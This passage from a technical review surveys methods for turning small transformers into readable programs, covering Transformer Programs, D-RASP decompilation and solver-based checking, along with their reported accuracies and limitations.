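Rules of this kind should work less well on longer inputs, because there are more possible orders to tell apart. Accuracy did fall when Friedman and colleagues raised the maximum length and the number of different tokens to 16. Standard transformers got worse too, but by much less, and in the hardest setting they were more than 50 percentage points ahead. Standard transformers did better on most tasks at every size. The exceptions were the two histogram tasks, probably because Transformer Programs have counting built in.

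### Tagging names and classifying text

The method also works on ordinary text if each word is represented by several categorical variables. Friedman and colleagues did this because, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a one-hot vector per word would make every predicate matrix enormous. The model learns during training which words share a value.

Transformer Programs have been tested on named entity recognition, the task of marking which words in a news sentence name a person, organisation, place or something else. Performance is usually measured by F1, which combines the share of marked names that are correct with the share of true names found. The best Transformer Program scored 76.1, a standard transformer 70.5, and a baseline that gives each word its most common label 66.2. Both networks were small and learned from about 14,000 sentences, so the result doesn't show that Transformer Programs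 could compete with large pretrained models.

The code shows part of how the program distinguishes places from organisations. One attention head copies a variable from the previous word. One value of that variable covers "at" and "In", and it makes the label "place" more likely for the word that follows. That value also covers "Saturday" and "match", so the learned categories only roughly follow grammar.

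On four text classification tasks, the Transformer Programs scored either within three points of the standard transformers or slightly above them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on three of the tasks a baseline that ignores word order scored within about one point of the Transformer Program, which left little for the attention heads to add.

### Adaptive Transformer Programs

In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to close the gap with standard transformers by changing the training method and the attention heads.

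Their change to training affects how the model makes its discrete choices. Sparsemax, an alternative to softmax, gives an option a weight of exactly zero once it falls far enough behind. For two options with scores of 2 and 0.5, softmax gives weights of 82 and 18 percent, while sparsemax gives 100 and 0. Lai-Dang and colleagues started with the Gumbel-Softmax and moved gradually to a noisy version of sparsemax as the temperature fell:

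$$y = (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{soft}} + \alpha\, y_{\text{sparse}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau_1 - \tau}{\tau_1 - \tau_2} .$$

Here $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the temperatures at which the transition starts and ends. Training can explore many options early and then narrow them to a few.

The heads also became more flexible. A categorical head now blends its yes-or-no matching with attention based on graded scores. A small network sets the proportions based on how far the yes-or-no attention differs from a reference distribution. Numerical heads add position information to the values they sum, so a match's contribution can depend on where it occurs.

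Lai-Dang and colleagues compared their models with Transformer Programs that they trained themselves. Accuracy rose most on the double histogram task, from 66.8 to 91.8 percent. But Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.4 percent on that task with the original method, so much of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Accuracy on the most-frequent task rose from 76.4 to 80.8 percent. On the other algorithmic tasks, where the baseline was already about 98 percent or higher, accuracy changed by less than half a point. The F1 score for entity recognition fell slightly, from 75.8 to 75.1. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) built their own version of Lai-Dang and colleagues' changes. It averaged 65.0 percent on the most-frequent task, against 81.8 percent for the original method.

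The clearer benefit is that programs got shorter on every task. The one for classifying questions shrank from 5,520 lines to 827. It is less clear whether the code still describes the whole model. Lai-Dang and colleagues left the extraction procedure largely unchanged, and the excerpts they print contain only yes-or-no predicates. If the trained heads still mix in graded scores, such predicates leave out part of the computation.

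### From lookup tables to formulas

A lookup table lists an MLP's output for each input but doesn't give a formula. To make formulas easy to find, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed the Discrete Transformer in *Weights to Code*. Its residual stream is a list of single numbers. A head picks one position and copies a number from it unchanged. Small MLPs do all the arithmetic, each reading two numbers and writing one, and a weighted sum at the end gives the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained the model with Lai-Dang and colleagues' transition from softmax to sparsemax.

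They extract a program in four steps:

1. Record each head's attention on validation data and check it against two patterns. In one, the head always reads from a fixed distance back. In the other, it reads the largest or smallest value among the last few. Zhang and colleagues call this hypothesis testing, though it is a comparison with set thresholds and not a statistical test.
2. Record the inputs and outputs of each small MLP and run symbolic regression, a search through possible formulas for one that is short and fits the data.
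3. Start from the final sum, drop terms with very small weights, and replace each remaining variable with its formula until only the inputs are left.
4. Simplify the result with algebra software.

One task asks whether exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Let $c$ be the current bit and $p$ the previous one, which the heads copy. The extracted MLP and output are

$$v = 3.57\,(p - 0.41)(c - 0.41) - 0.61, \qquad y = -0.56\,v + 0.17\,c + 0.17\,p .$$

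Multiplying this out and rounding gives $y = c + p - 2cp$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The formula is exact on bits, but it may not describe how the MLP works inside. The MLP has no operation for multiplying its inputs, and symbolic regression only has to match its output on the four possible pairs of bits.

Some formulas are also hard to recognise. The program for addition modulo 3 contains the term $1.05/(s - 2.53)$, where $s$ is the sum of two numbers. The program gives the right answers for whole numbers, but it would be hard to guess from this term that the task is to find a remainder.

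Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 24 whole-number tasks, and the extracted programs were perfectly accurate on 20 of them. They came close on balanced brackets (98 percent) and binary addition (99 percent), but failed at dividing a binary number by 3 (67 percent) and simulating motion in a magnetic field (2 percent). MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, solved 21 of the same tasks. Unlike MIPS, the Discrete Transformer can handle quantities that aren't whole numbers, and it predicted the outputs of five such tasks with small errors.

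These scores come from favourable conditions. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules the formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes. For tasks that build up a result over the sequence, such as parity, the model is given its earlier answers, so each step only has to combine the last answer with the next input, much like the scratchpad that Zhou and colleagues used. This makes the perfect score on parity less surprising, even though ordinary transformers fail to learn parity in a way that works on longer inputs. With 10 inputs, the next one is always nine places before the latest answer. The printed program for addition modulo 3 hard-codes this 9, so it would read the wrong number if there were 11 inputs.

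The architecture lets researchers influence which algorithm the model finds. To take the larger of two numbers, the model normally computes $p + \mathrm{ReLU}(c - p)$. When Zhang and colleagues removed the MLPs, it learned an attention head that copies the larger value. In a task that simulates a spring, each value depends on the two before it. When the researchers hid those two values from the model, it found an equivalent rule that uses the value three steps back.

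### Is training the bottleneck?

A Transformer Program can fail at a task because its components can't express a solution or because training doesn't find one. Friedman and colleagues think training is the main problem, since for many of their tasks they could write a perfect Transformer Program by hand.

Friedman and colleagues examined this for the task of reversing strings of up to 16 tokens. In the two-layer solution, the first head finds the end of the string, the MLP works out which position to read from, and the second head copies the token. They set parts of this solution by hand and trained the rest. A head's "variables" here are its three gates.

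| Parts set by hand | Accuracy in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |
| Both heads and the choice of MLP inputs | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| The same, except the MLP inputs | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| The same, except the first head's predicate | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| The same, except the first head's variables | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| The same, except the second head's predicate | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
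| The same, except the second head's variables | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |

The model can express the solution, and training can fill in the MLP's arithmetic, but training mostly fails to find the right attention. A likely reason is that the first layer must compute the right position and the second head must read it, and neither step helps without the other.

The Discrete Transformer has similar trouble. A two-layer version failed to learn the parity of the last three bits when each MLP could read only two numbers, even though it could have combined two bits in the first layer and added the third in the second. On the spring task, lowering the temperature more slowly while training an oversized model greatly reduced its error. Making the choices discrete can also destroy a solution that training has already found. An addition model trained by Lee and colleagues got 90.5 percent of answers right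 partway through training, but the program extracted from it at that point got only 14.2 percent.

The case is weaker for tasks where any solution is awkward to write. Each query value can match only one key value, so a head can't easily select "all smaller tokens", which is the first step in Weiss and colleagues' sorting program. When Friedman and colleagues allowed several matches in preliminary experiments, the programs became harder to understand and accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that this restriction wasn't what limited accuracy.

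For the most-frequent task, the evidence points partly the other way, because more expressive heads helped more than better training. When Lai-Dang and colleagues removed their changes one at a time, accuracy fell from 80.8 to 78.6 percent without the new training method, and to 75.0 percent without the graded attention scores that make the heads more expressive. This is a single task, though, and they give no figures for variation between runs. Lee and colleagues did write a correct program for this task by hand, but it relies on a lookup table that grows roughly as $N^V$ for inputs of length $N$ and $V$ different tokens.

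The two explanations are hard to separate in such cases, because a restricted set of operations makes solutions longer, and longer solutions are harder for training to find. Friedman and colleagues' explanation is well supported for reversing, where a short solution exists but training does not find it. For ranking by frequency, better training might not be enough without better components.

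## Can an ordinary trained transformer be translated into a program?

Friedman and colleagues could convert their Transformer Programs into Python because they had restricted the architecture before training. To decompile an ordinary transformer, researchers must work with the weights gradient descent produced. They have tried training a second neural network to predict the program, and deriving the program from the weights by algebra.

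### Neural networks that guess the program

Tracr can supply the training data for the first approach. Researchers generate random RASP programs, compile them, and train a network to recover the program from the weights. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, made about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights, with programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler is a transformer modelled on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text system. It takes each weight matrix as one token and writes the program piece by piece.

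The decompiler reproduced 26 percent of 1,000 new programs exactly. For 73 percent, including those, its output computed the same function as the original. For example, it might write `abs(x)` where the original has `x if x > 0 else 0`, which makes no difference if `x` is a count, since counts are never negative. The paper's abstract also reports exact recovery in over 30 percent of cases, but this comes from an easier test, in which the decompiler was given the correct program up to each token it had to predict. In that test, only 41 percent of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original, perhaps because it couldn't build on its own earlier output.

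According to *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Langosco and colleagues also used such a network to generate RASP code from Tracr models, and applied the same idea to detect trojans (hidden planted behaviours) in image models.

Compiled weights are unusually easy to decompile because they are mostly zeros, arranged in regular patterns. Baker's Cambridge master's thesis, *Inverse Tracr* (2023), tested decompilation on less regular weights too. Besides Tracr's own models, it covers models compressed with Lindner and colleagues' method and "natural" models, whose weights all start out random and are trained to imitate a compiled model layer by layer.

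| Models to decompile | Distinct models, roughly | Program tokens correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 900,000 | 73.0 |
| Compressed | 150,000 | 66.4 |
| Trained to imitate compiled models | 71,000 | 60.2 |

Accuracy fell as the weights became more realistic, but the amount of training data fell too, and Baker could not separate the two causes for the compressed models. The decompiler got fewer than 1 percent of whole programs right on compiled and compressed models, partly because the scoring compares tokens by position, so one missing line makes all later lines count as wrong.

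Even the natural models had a compiled model to guide every layer. An ordinary transformer has no such guide, and no known program to compare the decompiler's answer with. Thurnherr and Riesen add that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles, which would rule out using it on large models. A more basic problem is that a network trained this way produces a program for any weights it receives, whether or not the model works like a short program.

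### A language that fits trained weights

Huang and colleagues took the algebraic approach in 2026. Their dialect, D-RASP (for "Decompiled RASP"), can express a trained transformer exactly. They first rewrite the whole model in D-RASP, then shorten the program as far as they can without changing the model's predictions much.

A D-RASP program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`, which hold a one-hot vector for the token and for the position number. It has four operations. The first, `select`, gives a score to each pair of positions:

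$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s) .$$

Here $v_q(i)$ is the query variable at the reading position $i$, $v_k(s)$ is the key variable at a position $s$ that it may read from, and $A$ is a matrix written into the program. If both variables are `token`, $A$ has a row and a column for every token, and its entry for (a, b) is the score when the query is token a and the key is token b. The entries can be any real numbers, whereas a RASP selector allows only yes or no. A selector can also score keys independently of the query.

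The second operation, `aggregate`, adds up one or more selectors to get attention scores, then applies a causal mask and softmax and averages a variable with the resulting weights, as an ordinary attention head does. The third, `element_wise_op`, represents an MLP and works like RASP's elementwise operations. The last, `project`, multiplies a variable by a matrix to get a score for each token in the vocabulary. The program adds up the scores from all its `project` lines to predict the next token.

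Softmax makes exact translation possible because a trained head can spread its attention in any proportions. Attending with equal weights, as in C-RASP, or to a single position, as in B-RASP, would only approximate such a head. Huang and colleagues also proved that D-RASP programs can compute exactly what C-RASP programs can if they don't use `pos`, round their intermediate results to a fixed precision, and have only logarithms of positive rational numbers or minus infinity in their matrices.

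### One variable for every path

The translation relies on the residual stream being a sum. Before the first layer, the stream at position $i$ is $E t_i + P p_i$, where $t_i$ and $p_i$ are the one-hot vectors for the token and the position, and $E$ and $P$ are the embedding matrices. A first-layer head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ computes a score from two such sums, which multiplies out into four terms:

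$$
\begin{aligned}
(E t_i + P p_i)^\top Q^\top K\,(E t_s + P p_s) ={}& t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s + t_i^\top (E^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_s \\
&+ p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K E)\, t_s + p_i^\top (P^\top Q^\top K P)\, p_s .
\end{aligned}
$$

Each term is a D-RASP selector whose $A$ is the matrix in brackets. In order, the four terms score token against token, token against position, position against token, and position against position. A head that attends to earlier copies of the current token has its large entries in the first matrix, and a head that always attends to the previous position has them in the fourth.

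The model's dimensions, which have no meaning individually, do not appear in these matrices. With 26 letters, the first matrix is 26 × 26 whether the residual stream has 16 dimensions or 256. Earlier translations of transformers into logic usually needed a separate formula for each dimension, so their length grew with the model's width.

The head's output also splits into an average of token vectors and an average of position vectors. Each becomes a new variable, and heads in later layers read these as well as `token` and `pos`. A variable therefore stands for one path through the network, such as "tokens collected by the first-layer head, then averaged again by a second-layer head". An MLP isn't linear, so the exact translation can't divide its output among its inputs. It treats the output as one new variable, and further paths start from there.

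A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines: four selectors, two aggregations, one MLP, five projections and the final softmax. The programs for larger models become unmanageable. With four heads per layer, and with each MLP divided into one part per input to make it easier to interpret, every layer multiplies the number of variables by 10. The last layer of a four-layer model starts with 2,000 variables, and each of its four heads needs a selector for every pair of variables, so that layer has 16 million selectors and the full program has 16,201,616 lines.

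### Replacing layer normalisation with a constant

Layer normalisation stands in the way of this algebra. Its divisor depends on all the variables at once, so the paths no longer add up separately. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the division with almost no effect on the model's behaviour:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta .$$

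On the left, $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. On the right, the constant $\gamma'$ does not depend on $x$, so the step is linear and can merge into the neighbouring matrices. If the two sides are exactly equal, the D-RASP program provably computes the same function as the transformer, and its variables are enough to reconstruct the residual stream at every layer.

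In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) found evidence that transformers can work without layer normalisation. They removed it from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Removing it everywhere at once broke the models beyond repair, so they replaced one normalisation step at a time with division by its average standard deviation, and trained the model a little further after each replacement.

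The finished models predicted text almost as well as before. Their loss, which measures prediction error, was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with normalisation, on losses of about 2.4 to 2.8. Further training didn't close the gap. These figures are for a collection of texts filtered to exclude characters absent from the training data. On the unfiltered collection, very large errors on a handful of sequences raised the largest model's average loss from 2.4 to 130.

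Removing normalisation also made the models easier to analyse. A standard estimate of each attention head's direct contribution to an output was off by about half in the smallest GPT-2 before the change and exact afterwards.

These experiments show that a transformer can learn to work without layer normalisation, but Baroni and colleagues had to retrain the weights to achieve this. Huang and colleagues don't retrain the model before translating it, and only look for constants that work with its existing weights. A particular model may therefore not satisfy the assumption, so they have to test each model.

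### Cutting 16 million lines to three

Most of the lines in a full translation have little effect on the model's predictions. To find the ones that matter, Huang and colleagues put a trainable gate on every connection. An open gate passes on the real output of the earlier component. A closed gate passes on a learned constant, the same for every input and position, which carries no information about the input. Training adjusts the gates, the constants and the replacements for layer normalisation to minimise

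$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{pruned model}\big) + \lambda \cdot (\text{expected number of open gates}) .$$

The first term measures how far the pruned model's predictions are from the original's, and the second rewards closing gates. During training, a gate that has not settled open or closed sometimes passes a blend of the real output and the constant, which shows whether opening it further would help. A higher $\lambda$ gives a shorter program that usually matches the model less closely.

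The pipeline avoids writing out all 16 million lines by pruning in stages. It first prunes connections between whole heads and MLPs, where closing one gate removes every path through it. It then splits the surviving connections into paths and prunes those. Finally, it multiplies out the attention scores of the remaining heads, as in the four-term formula above, and removes the terms that make no difference. Along the way, it tries to replace each MLP that has several inputs with a sum of newly trained single-input MLPs. This usually works, and 88 percent of the MLP operations in the published programs have a single input.

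Huang and colleagues judge a decompiled program by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every scored position. They count decompilation as successful if a program reaches 90 percent, and they keep the shortest program that does. The models train on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but the pruning and the match test use inputs of up to 150. A program must therefore also reproduce the model's behavior, including its mistakes, on inputs longer than any in the model's training data.

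Pruning produced the same three-line program from the translations of two models that find the most frequent letter in a string. The full translation has 56 lines for the single-layer model and 16,201,616 lines for the four-layer model. The three-line program averages all the token vectors, uses each letter's share of the input as its score, and applies the softmax.

### Naming the matrices that remain

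A program with few lines may still contain large, unexplained matrices. In the last step, Huang and colleagues try to replace each matrix with a simple pattern from a library, such as `k == q` (the key equals the query) or `k == q-1` (the key is one less). They accept a pattern if match accuracy stays above 95 percent of its value after pruning. For MLPs, the library contains functions such as "keep only the largest entry".

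The library covered 34 percent of the selectors, 30 percent of the projections and 19 percent of the MLP operations in the published programs. The pipeline pushes the entries of the other matrices towards zeros and whole numbers and displays the matrices as heatmaps. For the other MLPs, it shows sample inputs with their outputs. Readers therefore still have to interpret much of a typical program from heatmaps and examples.

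Replacing matrices can also make a program less accurate. The average match accuracy stayed at 95 percent, but it fell from 94 to 86 percent for one program that counts from one number up to another, and from 92 to 80 percent for one that finds the majority in each of three interleaved strings of bits. Both had counted as successes before this step. Other models trained on the same two tasks gave programs that stayed above 90 percent.

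### A program for copying

In one task, the model sees a list of different numbers between BOS and a separator, SEP, and must write the list again, followed by an end token, EOS. With clearer names and without its special rules for BOS and SEP, the extracted program is:

```
s1         = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k == q-1))
previous   = aggregate(s1, token)
s2         = select(q=token, k=previous, op=(k == q))
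following  = aggregate(s2, token)
prediction = softmax(project(following) + bias)
```

For the list 14, 23, 6, it produces these values once the model has written all three numbers:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `token` | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP | 14 | 23 | 6 |
| `previous` | – | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | SEP | 14 | 23 |
| Next token | | | | | 14 | 23 | 6 | EOS |

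At position 5, the current token is 14. So far, `previous` is 14 only at position 2, which holds 23, so the program outputs 23. At SEP, one of the special rules retrieves the first number. At position 7, the match is at SEP, so no number is left to copy, and the program outputs EOS, which the bias makes the default.

This is an induction head, a mechanism that Elhage and colleagues found by hand and Zhou and colleagues expected a transformer to use for this task. The pipeline recovered it automatically from a two-layer model with one head per layer. The program matches the model on 94 percent of inputs.

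The same example shows why circuits, unlike programs, are usually tied to one input length. The pair of numbers that determines the next output could be anywhere in the list, so a circuit drawn over positions would need a connection from every place the pair might be. The program needs a single `aggregate` line, which also specifies what the head copies. The approaches are still closely related, since Huang and colleagues took their pruning method from research on finding circuits.

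### A program for nested brackets

Another model learned which symbols may come next in a string of brackets nested at most four deep. Its program has four lines:

```
shares     = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
allowed    = element_wise_op(shares)
scores     = project(allowed)
prediction = sigmoid(scores)
```

With no selector, `aggregate` gives every position the same weight, so `shares` holds the proportions of BOS, opening brackets and closing brackets so far. The elementwise operation turns these proportions into a positive or negative score for each symbol. The program can allow several symbols at once because it uses a sigmoid rather than a softmax.

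After BOS and "(()(", there have been one BOS, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, which makes the shares 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Two more opening brackets change them to 1/7, 5/7 and 1/7. The program then decides as follows:

| Next symbol | Condition | After "(()(" | After "(()(((" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | opening − closing < 4 × BOS | 0.4 < 0.8: yes | 4/7 < 4/7: no |
| ) | opening > closing | 0.6 > 0.2: yes | 5/7 > 1/7: yes |
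| EOS | opening = closing | 0.6 ≠ 0.2: no | 5/7 ≠ 1/7: no |

The second string is already four deep, so another opening bracket would break the rule. The program handles this correctly without knowing the string's length, because BOS occurs exactly once and so its share serves as the unit for counting. The program is also simpler than the B-RASP program for two levels of nesting, which looks for each bracket's partner.

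The program matches the model on 99 percent of inputs, but the conditions in the table are Huang and colleagues' interpretation of the second line. No function in the library fitted the MLP in that line, so they inferred the conditions from the MLP's outputs on sample strings.

Models for depths 2 and 12 also count brackets, but their heads give opening and closing brackets unequal weight, so later lines of the programs have to compensate. The program for depth 2 has nine lines, more than twice as many as the one for depth 4.

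### Which models could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. For each task or language, they tried a range of model sizes and training settings, then kept the model that did best on inputs longer than those in training.

| | Models that generalised | Of these, decompiled | Models that did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
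|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks on which no model generalised were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated letters. Some of the additional models trained on the other eight tasks didn't generalise either, and none of those could be decompiled.

This fits Zhou and colleagues' conjecture about short programs and longer inputs. The decompiled models add evidence about what happens inside the transformer, at least for tasks where the program is readable. In their plain-language conference summary, Huang and colleagues conclude that "some Transformers internally implement simple RASP programs", and the results support that wording.

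### Does a failure reveal the model or the method?

Huang and colleagues also conclude from the failures that models that don't generalise probably rely on tangled rules of thumb, so no short program exists for them. They say they never claimed the method would work on every model, and regard its failures as "an interesting scientific insight about transformers". They concede that it could miss a short program that does exist if a model depends on layer normalisation or if its MLPs can't be split, but they think this is uncommon.

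Among the formal languages, five of the 14 models that generalised could not be decompiled, although all five were perfectly accurate on the longest inputs. Layer normalisation was the obstacle each time. One of the five languages is equivalent to the flip-flop task, which has no C-RASP program, so that failure agrees with the theory. The failure on brackets nested at most three deep is harder to explain, because changing the 4 to a 3 in the program above gives a short program for that language. The model may have learned a more complicated method, or an equally simple one that happens to use normalisation.

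A transformer can use layer normalisation and still run a short program. The standard proof that C-RASP programs compile into transformers uses layer normalisation to turn small differences between counts into clear yes-or-no values. A model built this way would run a short program by construction, but could fail this test. Huang and colleagues argue that the assumption is a minor limitation because it tends to hold for models that generalise, and those are the models expected to contain short programs. This argument assumes part of what the experiment is meant to show.

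They do have evidence that normalisation isn't the only obstacle. When they left it in place and pruned the models that had failed, most still needed a large share of their connections to reach 90 percent match accuracy. This suggests that the computation is spread out in many of these models. It is weaker evidence that no short program exists for them, because the test pruned only connections between whole components.

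Decompilation can also fail because the match test includes long inputs, on which a model may behave erratically. Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs, and tried to match them only up to length 50. Three could then be decompiled. For the other three, replacing layer normalisation still brought match accuracy close to zero. So half of these failures came from behaviour outside the training range, and the three decompiled models did have simpler descriptions within it. Those descriptions don't explain why the models go wrong on longer inputs, because they stop matching there.

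The link between generalising and being decompilable also becomes less clean with different random seeds. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained 10 models that differed only in their random seed:

| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 |
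| Count from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sort | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copy, all tokens different | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Copy, all neighbouring pairs different | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Reverse, all tokens different | 8 | 9 | 4 |

At least three models were decompiled even though they had not generalised, and at least three generalised but could not be decompiled. Some of these may have scored close to the 90 percent cut-off used for both labels. The overall association is still strong, but failing to decompile a particular model does not reliably predict how it will behave on longer inputs.

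The last column shows that a task doesn't determine the program either, and that the program can change within one training run. If no pair of neighbouring tokens occurs twice in a string, a model can copy the string by finding where its last two tokens occurred before. At step 3,300 of training, one model did this with two selectors, one for each token, and added their scores so that the position matching both scored highest. By the end of training, it instead used a joint variable, computed by the first MLP, with an entry for every combination of three tokens. The model was almost perfectly accurate on long inputs at both points, so its accuracy didn't show that the program had changed.

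## Does having the code mean understanding the model?

Researchers who extract a program from a transformer may claim any of four things: that the program gives the same outputs as the model, that a person can follow it, that it solves the task correctly, or that someone can check that it does. A reader can often judge all four at once for a two- or three-line program, but some of these claims can be true of a longer program learned from data while others are false.

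In October 2026, Lee and colleagues examined this question using Transformer Programs, models that Friedman and colleagues designed to convert directly into Python. Lee's team trained 2,160 of these models on nine tasks, with 48 model sizes per task and five random seeds per size. Seven tasks came from the original paper. The other two were adding two one- or two-digit numbers, and doing the same sums with a letter before each digit to mark its place.

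### Correct tokens and correct answers

Friedman and colleagues had measured the share of correct output tokens. Lee and colleagues also measured the share of completely correct answers, because one wrong digit makes a sum wrong. The table gives the best model for each task, first with the original training and then after any changes to the data or the model that helped. The last column shows whether further checks found wrong answers from the final models.

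| Task | Tokens correct (%) | Whole answers correct (%) | Whole answers after changes (%) | Errors found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100 | 100 | 100 | no |
| Sort | 100 | 100 | 100 | no |
| Reverse | 99.96 | 99.79 | 99.79 | yes |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89 | 98.60 | 98.60 | yes |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35 | 95.75 | 96.50 | yes |
| Double histogram | 98.41 | 97.45 | 100 | no |
| Addition with letters | 91.52 | 39.66 | 84.22 | yes |
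| Most frequent | 82.89 | 16.45 | 57.60 | yes |
| Addition | 75.12 | 2.73 | 76.30 | yes |

The adder that got 75 percent of its tokens right got fewer than 3 percent of its sums right. Part of the gap arises because the token score also counts the filler after the end of an answer, which is probably easier to predict than digits. The improved adder still returns 31 for 19 + 22, instead of 41.

These are the best models, and typical ones did worse. For addition, three of the five random seeds produced models that got no sums right, and accuracy on the double histogram ranged from 32.0 to 97.5 percent between seeds. The improved figure for the most-frequent task is also hard to compare with the original, because it comes from a test with more ties and a model that had not yet been made fully discrete.

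### A program that cannot answer "seven"

One histogram program got every answer right on its test set. Its inputs have up to seven tokens drawn from six symbols, and it has to report how often each token occurs. On seven copies of the symbol 4, it should return seven at every position but returns six. In outline, the code does this:

```
count  = number of positions holding the same token     # 7
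scores = one score for each label from 1 to 6
answer = the label with the highest score               # 6
```

The count is correct, but the classifier that turns it into an answer takes its labels from the training data, and no training example needed the label 7. Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs need it. Lee and colleagues could find the cause of this error from the code, but not from a test score.

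But that was only part of the cause. They ran every possible input through another histogram model of the same size, trained with a different seed, and found 42 wrong answers. Six were the inputs with seven equal tokens. The other 36 contained a token that occurred six times, even though the model had a label for six. A test of 2,000 inputs drawn uniformly at random would miss all 42 errors about 78 percent of the time.

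Lee and colleagues then added many inputs with counts of six and seven to the training data and retrained the model with five seeds. All five new models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly. The researchers tested the discrete neural networks, not the extracted Python, so the result applies to the code only if the conversion is exact.

The same idea worked badly for sorting. Adding inputs with many repeated numbers to the training data fixed the targeted errors but raised the average number of errors from 11 to 48, out of 19,530 possible inputs. The researchers retrained about 30 sorting models on various mixtures of data, and one sorted every input correctly.

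Nor did the repair make the histogram program easier to follow. One might expect the new version to count seven and then choose the label 7 on the strength of that count. In the retrained program that Lee and colleagues traced, the count of seven actually favours the label 6:

| Contribution to the score | Label 6 | Label 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count (7) | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| Sum of the counts over matching positions (49) | 102.8 | 192.6 |
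| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

The correct answer wins because of the 49, a quantity that nobody writing a histogram program would think of computing.

### Which model does the code reproduce?

The extracted Python is meant to match the final, discrete model. Earlier in training, when each choice is still a weighted mix of several options, the model may behave quite differently.

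One example is Lee and colleagues' addition model, whose accuracy dropped from 90.50 to 14.16 percent when the program was extracted, even though the program was scored more leniently, with the filler ignored. Further training didn't preserve the early success either, and the run ended at 56.12 percent after 500 epochs. The double histogram shows the same problem. With improved training data, all five seeds passed 99.89 percent while their choices were still soft, but the final programs scored 32, 77, 92, 97 and 100 percent. Anyone who reports such a model's accuracy next to its code therefore has to say which version the figure belongs to.

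A program can also give the same answers as a model without being what the model uses to reach them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) describes replacing two attention heads in a model the size of GPT-2 Small with short programs that decide where to attend. The model's task was to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. After the whole model was trained further, it chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts. But removing both programs changed none of its choices, because the model could reach the answer another way.

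Most of that route already existed in the original model, which still made 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correctly when the two heads were removed. After the further training, it made all of them correctly without those heads. Somani then froze all weights outside the programs so that training could not build a new route around them. This produced a small circuit that runs from the embedding through one MLP and one program to the output. It makes the right choice on every prompt and fails if any of its connections is removed. Somani calls it a constructed object, not an explanation of the original model.

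### Checking a program with a solver

Running a test set can only find errors in the inputs it contains. To search more widely, Lee and colleagues used existing software that translates a Transformer Program into constraints for Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. A check runs as follows:

1. Fix the input length and the allowed tokens, and treat the token at each position as an unknown.
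2. Write every attention rule, lookup table and classifier score as a condition on those unknowns.
3. Add the condition that the output breaks the definition of the task. For the histogram, this means that some position's output differs from its token's true count.
4. Ask Z3 for an input that satisfies all the conditions.

If Z3 finds an input for which the program appears to give a wrong answer, the researchers run the Python program on that input to confirm the error. If Z3 proves that no such input exists, the program is correct for inputs of that length, provided that the constraints describe the program accurately and the definition of the task is complete. For the most-frequent task, the constraints required every token to appear in order of frequency but didn't specify how to order ties, so a program could have passed and still been wrong.

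The solver found errors despite high scores. The reversing program got 99.79 percent of test sequences right, but it turns 3, 1, 3 into 3, 3, 3. Somani had a similar result with a program meant to explain how a circuit handles quotation marks. The program matched all the examples used to fit it. A solver compared it with a small network that stood in for the circuit and found that the two give different outputs for a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks.

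Proving that there are no errors is much slower. For the double histogram program, Z3 needed about 100 minutes to check inputs of length seven, including the beginning-of-sequence token. At length eight, it had not finished after eight hours. Each extra position multiplies the number of possible inputs by six and adds comparisons to every attention head, so the constraints also grow. Lee and colleagues note that one program's timings don't establish how checking time grows in general.

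They checked the program at length eight by running it on all 279,936 inputs, and found no errors. At this scale, brute force worked better than the solver. It soon becomes impractical for longer inputs, since 20 tokens drawn from six symbols allow about 3.7 quadrillion inputs.

### Proofs for inputs of every length

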